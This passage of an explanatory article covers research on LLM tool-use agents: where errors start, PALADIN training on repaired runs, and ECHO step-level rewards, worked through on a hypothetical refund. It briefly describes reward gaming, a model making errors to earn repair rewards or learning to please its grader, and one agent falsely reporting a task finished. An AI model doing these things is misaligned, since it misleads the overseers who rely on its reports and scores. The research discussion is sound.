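| Tool output | 45.5% | 2,198 | 0.3% |
| Runtime | 68.8% | 944 | 63.8% |

Across all four groups, symptom and source differed in about 18% of the 4,306 failures. The models succeeded in 97.9% of tasks without disturbances, 86.9% with light ones, 72.4% with medium ones and 49.1% with heavy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, averaging 76.6% across the four groups, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, averaging 66.4%. None of the seven models is among the strongest available today.

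Damaged tool output caused the most failures but almost no cascades. Models usually chose the right tool and then took the wrong answer from its output, so the visible error was also the first one. Missing data was the hardest case, with a success rate of 14.2%. Some of those tasks may have been impossible. A human annotator could recover at least part of the answer in 41 of 60 sampled cases, but in only 7 of the 20 with heavy damage. Models got no credit for partial answers.

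Two disturbances together usually lowered success more than the harder of the two did alone. With heavy disturbances, success averaged 20.0% for the pairs and 29.2% for the harder disturbance in each pair alone.

The 63.8% for runtime faults is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these faults expose earlier mistakes in choosing tools or arguments. But under their rules, the source was a runtime failure in 97.6% of these cases, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

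Zheng and colleagues also found that correcting the recorded source would have saved the task in 71 of 98 failures (72.4%). In 48 of those 71, the source was the only error, so correcting it was guaranteed to work. The result for cascades is more informative, since the correction worked in 23 of 28. It worked in none of the 22 cases with several independent errors and in none of the runtime cases.

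Knowing where an error began can prevent wasted repairs. When GPT-5.4 mini made errors on unclear requests, the symptoms often suggested a problem with the arguments, but the rules traced many of the errors to the choice of tool. Adding instructions about arguments did not change its score of 21 out of 30. The rules also traced errors with cryptic tool names to the choice of tool. In that case, adding a plain name beside each cryptic one raised the score from 21 to 30.

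An engineer couldn't apply these rules directly to Maria's log. The program has information about which disturbance the researchers planted and which errors to expect from it, but a real log doesn't. The cascade rates also don't measure how often an error spreads from one call to another.

### Training on failed and repaired runs

Developers often train agents on successful runs, which contain few failures to learn from. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) made more than 50,000 training examples that include recovery from tool failures. They cut off a run at the point where a tool failed, and GPT-5 wrote a continuation in which the agent dealt with the failure. The training gave extra weight to the text of the recovery steps.

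The finished system also has a list of more than 55 failures with a suggested response to each. When a tool fails, the system looks up the closest match. For example, after a 401, the agent should check for a valid key and stop if there is none. After a 404, the agent should check the address before trying another tool.

The table shows the share of failures that four models recovered from. CRITIC, the strongest competing method in this test, uses a second model to spot errors and gives the agent a set of ready-made repairs.

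| Model | Original model | CRITIC | PALADIN without the list | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

Training on repaired runs evidently helped, because all four models recovered far more often even without the list. Training on successful runs alone raised Gemma's recovery rate only to 32.8%. But without the list, PALADIN did worse than CRITIC for every model, so a good part of the final result comes from looking up a repair rather than from what the model learned.

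The evaluation also overlapped with the training, because GPT-5 wrote the repairs in the training data, simulated the tools in the test and graded the results. The models may therefore partly have learned to produce what GPT-5 grades well. Vuddanti and colleagues report that the system keeps 95.2% of its recovery performance on unfamiliar tools. However, their recovery rates for unfamiliar errors are identical to those in their main test, which makes it hard to judge how well the training carries over. The models are all small and old by today's standards.

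PALADIN teaches an agent what to do after a tool fails. It doesn't address a run like Maria's, in which most of the damage came from a number the agent invented and the tools reported success.

### How ECHO assigns blame

ECHO, the training method that Diao and colleagues introduced with their four kinds of step, is meant for such runs. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the choices that earned higher scores more likely. A single score at the end of Maria's refund would count against all five calls, including the correct attempt to look up her orders. ECHO keeps the final score and adds smaller rewards and penalties for particular steps:

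1. The agent attempts each task eight times, and each attempt gets a final score.
2. A judge, the language model Kimi-K2.6 Thinking, reads each complete run. It proposes likely errors and repairs and notes how they are connected.
3. The judge then assesses up to eight steps separately. Six come from its proposals, and two are other steps that serve as a check for anything it missed. For each step, it gets only what the agent could see at that moment, without the rest of the run or its own earlier notes.
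4. The software discards labels without proper evidence. It also ignores whole categories of label unless a check by human annotators indicates that the judge is wrong in at most 10% of cases.
5. New errors and missed corrections receive penalties, and confirmed corrections receive rewards. Inherited errors receive neither.

The third step prevents the judge from using hindsight. Without it, the judge could blame the agent for reading Jonas Weber's payment details in call 3, even though no result had yet shown whose order it was.

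If several steps share responsibility for the same harm, the penalty is split equally among them. If the agent repairs its own error, the reward can't exceed half the penalty for making it. Without this cap, a model might learn to make mistakes to earn rewards for fixing them. The cap doesn't apply to outside faults, so an agent could earn the full reward for dealing with an expired token.

### Maria's refund in numbers

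Suppose the agent makes a sixth call that cancels the payment to Jonas Weber, and the shop's system confirms the cancellation. Suppose also that the judge checks only one requirement, that the agent refund no order but Maria's, and confirms that calls 2 and 5 are both faults. The calculation below uses the paper's settings but leaves out an extra weight for errors that spread.

1. **Harm:** an error that violates the only requirement counts as 1 if it is permanent and 0.5 if it is reversible. The agent could cancel the payment, so the harm is 0.5.
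2. **Sharing:** calls 2 and 5 are both responsible, so each takes half the harm, or 0.25.
3. **Penalty:** a quarter of the weight is for the fault itself and three quarters are for its share of the harm. Each call gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375. ECHO halves this to keep the step penalties small beside the final score, which leaves about 0.22.
4. **Repair:** the cancellation repairs the whole harm. Its weight is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and halving it gives about 0.31.
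5. **Cap:** the reward can't exceed half the penalty for call 2, so the agent gets only 0.11.

| Call | Kind of step | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2: uses the made-up order number | New error | −0.22 |
| 3 and 4: read the payment details and pay | Inherited errors | 0 |
| 5: emails the receipt | Missed correction | −0.22 |
| 6: cancels the payment | Successful correction | +0.11 |

Without the cap, the credit for the repair would exceed the penalty for the made-up number. This run would still end with a loss because of the missed correction, but an agent that cancelled the payment immediately would break even. That agent would be solely responsible for the harm, so it would lose 0.31 for the error and gain 0.31 for the repair. With the cap, it would lose about 0.16 overall.

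### Results on six benchmarks

Diao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 92 shop and airline tasks from τ²-bench. They compared the trained models with the originals and with models of the same size that other teams had trained to use tools. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | 4B: original | 4B: best rival | 4B: ECHO | 8B: original | 8B: best rival | 8B: ECHO |
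|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley v3, multi-turn | 25.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 28.9 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| Berkeley v4 | 38.6 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 41.6 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| tau-bench | 33.4 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 36.7 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| τ²-bench | 15.8 | 33.1 | 35.8 | 26.4 | 40.2 | 40.6 |
| ToolSandbox | 52.9 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 59.7 | 68.9 | 74.4 |
| ACEBench-Agent | 55.3 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.1 |

ECHO led on five of the six benchmarks at both model sizes. The exception at each size was ACEBench-Agent, which tests multi-step or multi-turn tasks in English and Chinese. The larger model's score there barely changed after training. Some of the leads are small enough to be due to chance, such as the 0.4 points on τ²-bench at 8B. The gains on ToolSandbox are more impressive because none of its tasks were in the training data.

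The rival models were trained differently, so the table doesn't show how much the careful division of blame contributed, but a separate comparison does. On τ²-bench, the 8B model scored 9.5 points higher with ECHO than with the final score alone. Simply penalising the first error in each run achieved most of that gain, about 6.7 points. No single simple rule was best on both benchmarks, and on the Berkeley tasks the best one was to penalise every error, which achieved about half of ECHO's 8.8-point gain.

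When the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, results worsened most when they removed the no-hindsight assessment and least when they removed the cap on repair rewards. The problem the cap is meant to prevent may therefore have been uncommon in these runs.

Individual runs illustrate how training changed the 8B model's behavior. When told to email "Mom", the trained model asked for her address, whereas the original had made one up. In another task, both models tried to order food, found that the customer wasn't logged in, and logged the customer in. The original model then said it had finished without placing the order, while the trained model placed it.

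### Larger models and mistaken judges

Diao and colleagues didn't test models with more than 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether ECHO would help the strongest agents, which make fewer of the simple errors that the small models learned to avoid. Training those agents with ECHO would also require a capable judge. Kimi-K2.6 is much larger than the models it judged in the study, but a company training its best model may have no stronger model to use as a judge.

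The judge's errors affect what the agent learns. If the judge mistook an inherited error for a new one, it would penalise a reasonable step. If it blamed an outside fault for the agent's own error, the cap would not apply to the repair. The human checks limit such mistakes, but they estimate average error rates on a sample and can't guarantee that any particular label is correct. As the agent changes during training, it may also produce runs unlike those in the sample.

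Diao and colleagues compared five judges and found that general skill with tools was a poor guide to choosing one. Qwen3.5-122B scored higher than Kimi on the Berkeley benchmark, but the agent trained with Kimi as its judge did 1.24 points better than the one trained with Qwen. The low accuracy of TRAJDEBUG and similar systems is a reason for caution, although their task is harder in that they must name one exact step in every run, whereas ECHO can leave a doubtful step unlabeled.

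Even with a perfect judge, training might not reduce an agent's mistakes. Within a single run, the cap keeps the rewards for repairing an error from exceeding the penalty for making it. But the same network produces both the errors and the repairs, so training that makes repairs more likely can also make errors more likely. Diao and colleagues construct a mathematical example in which this happens even though the cap works as intended.
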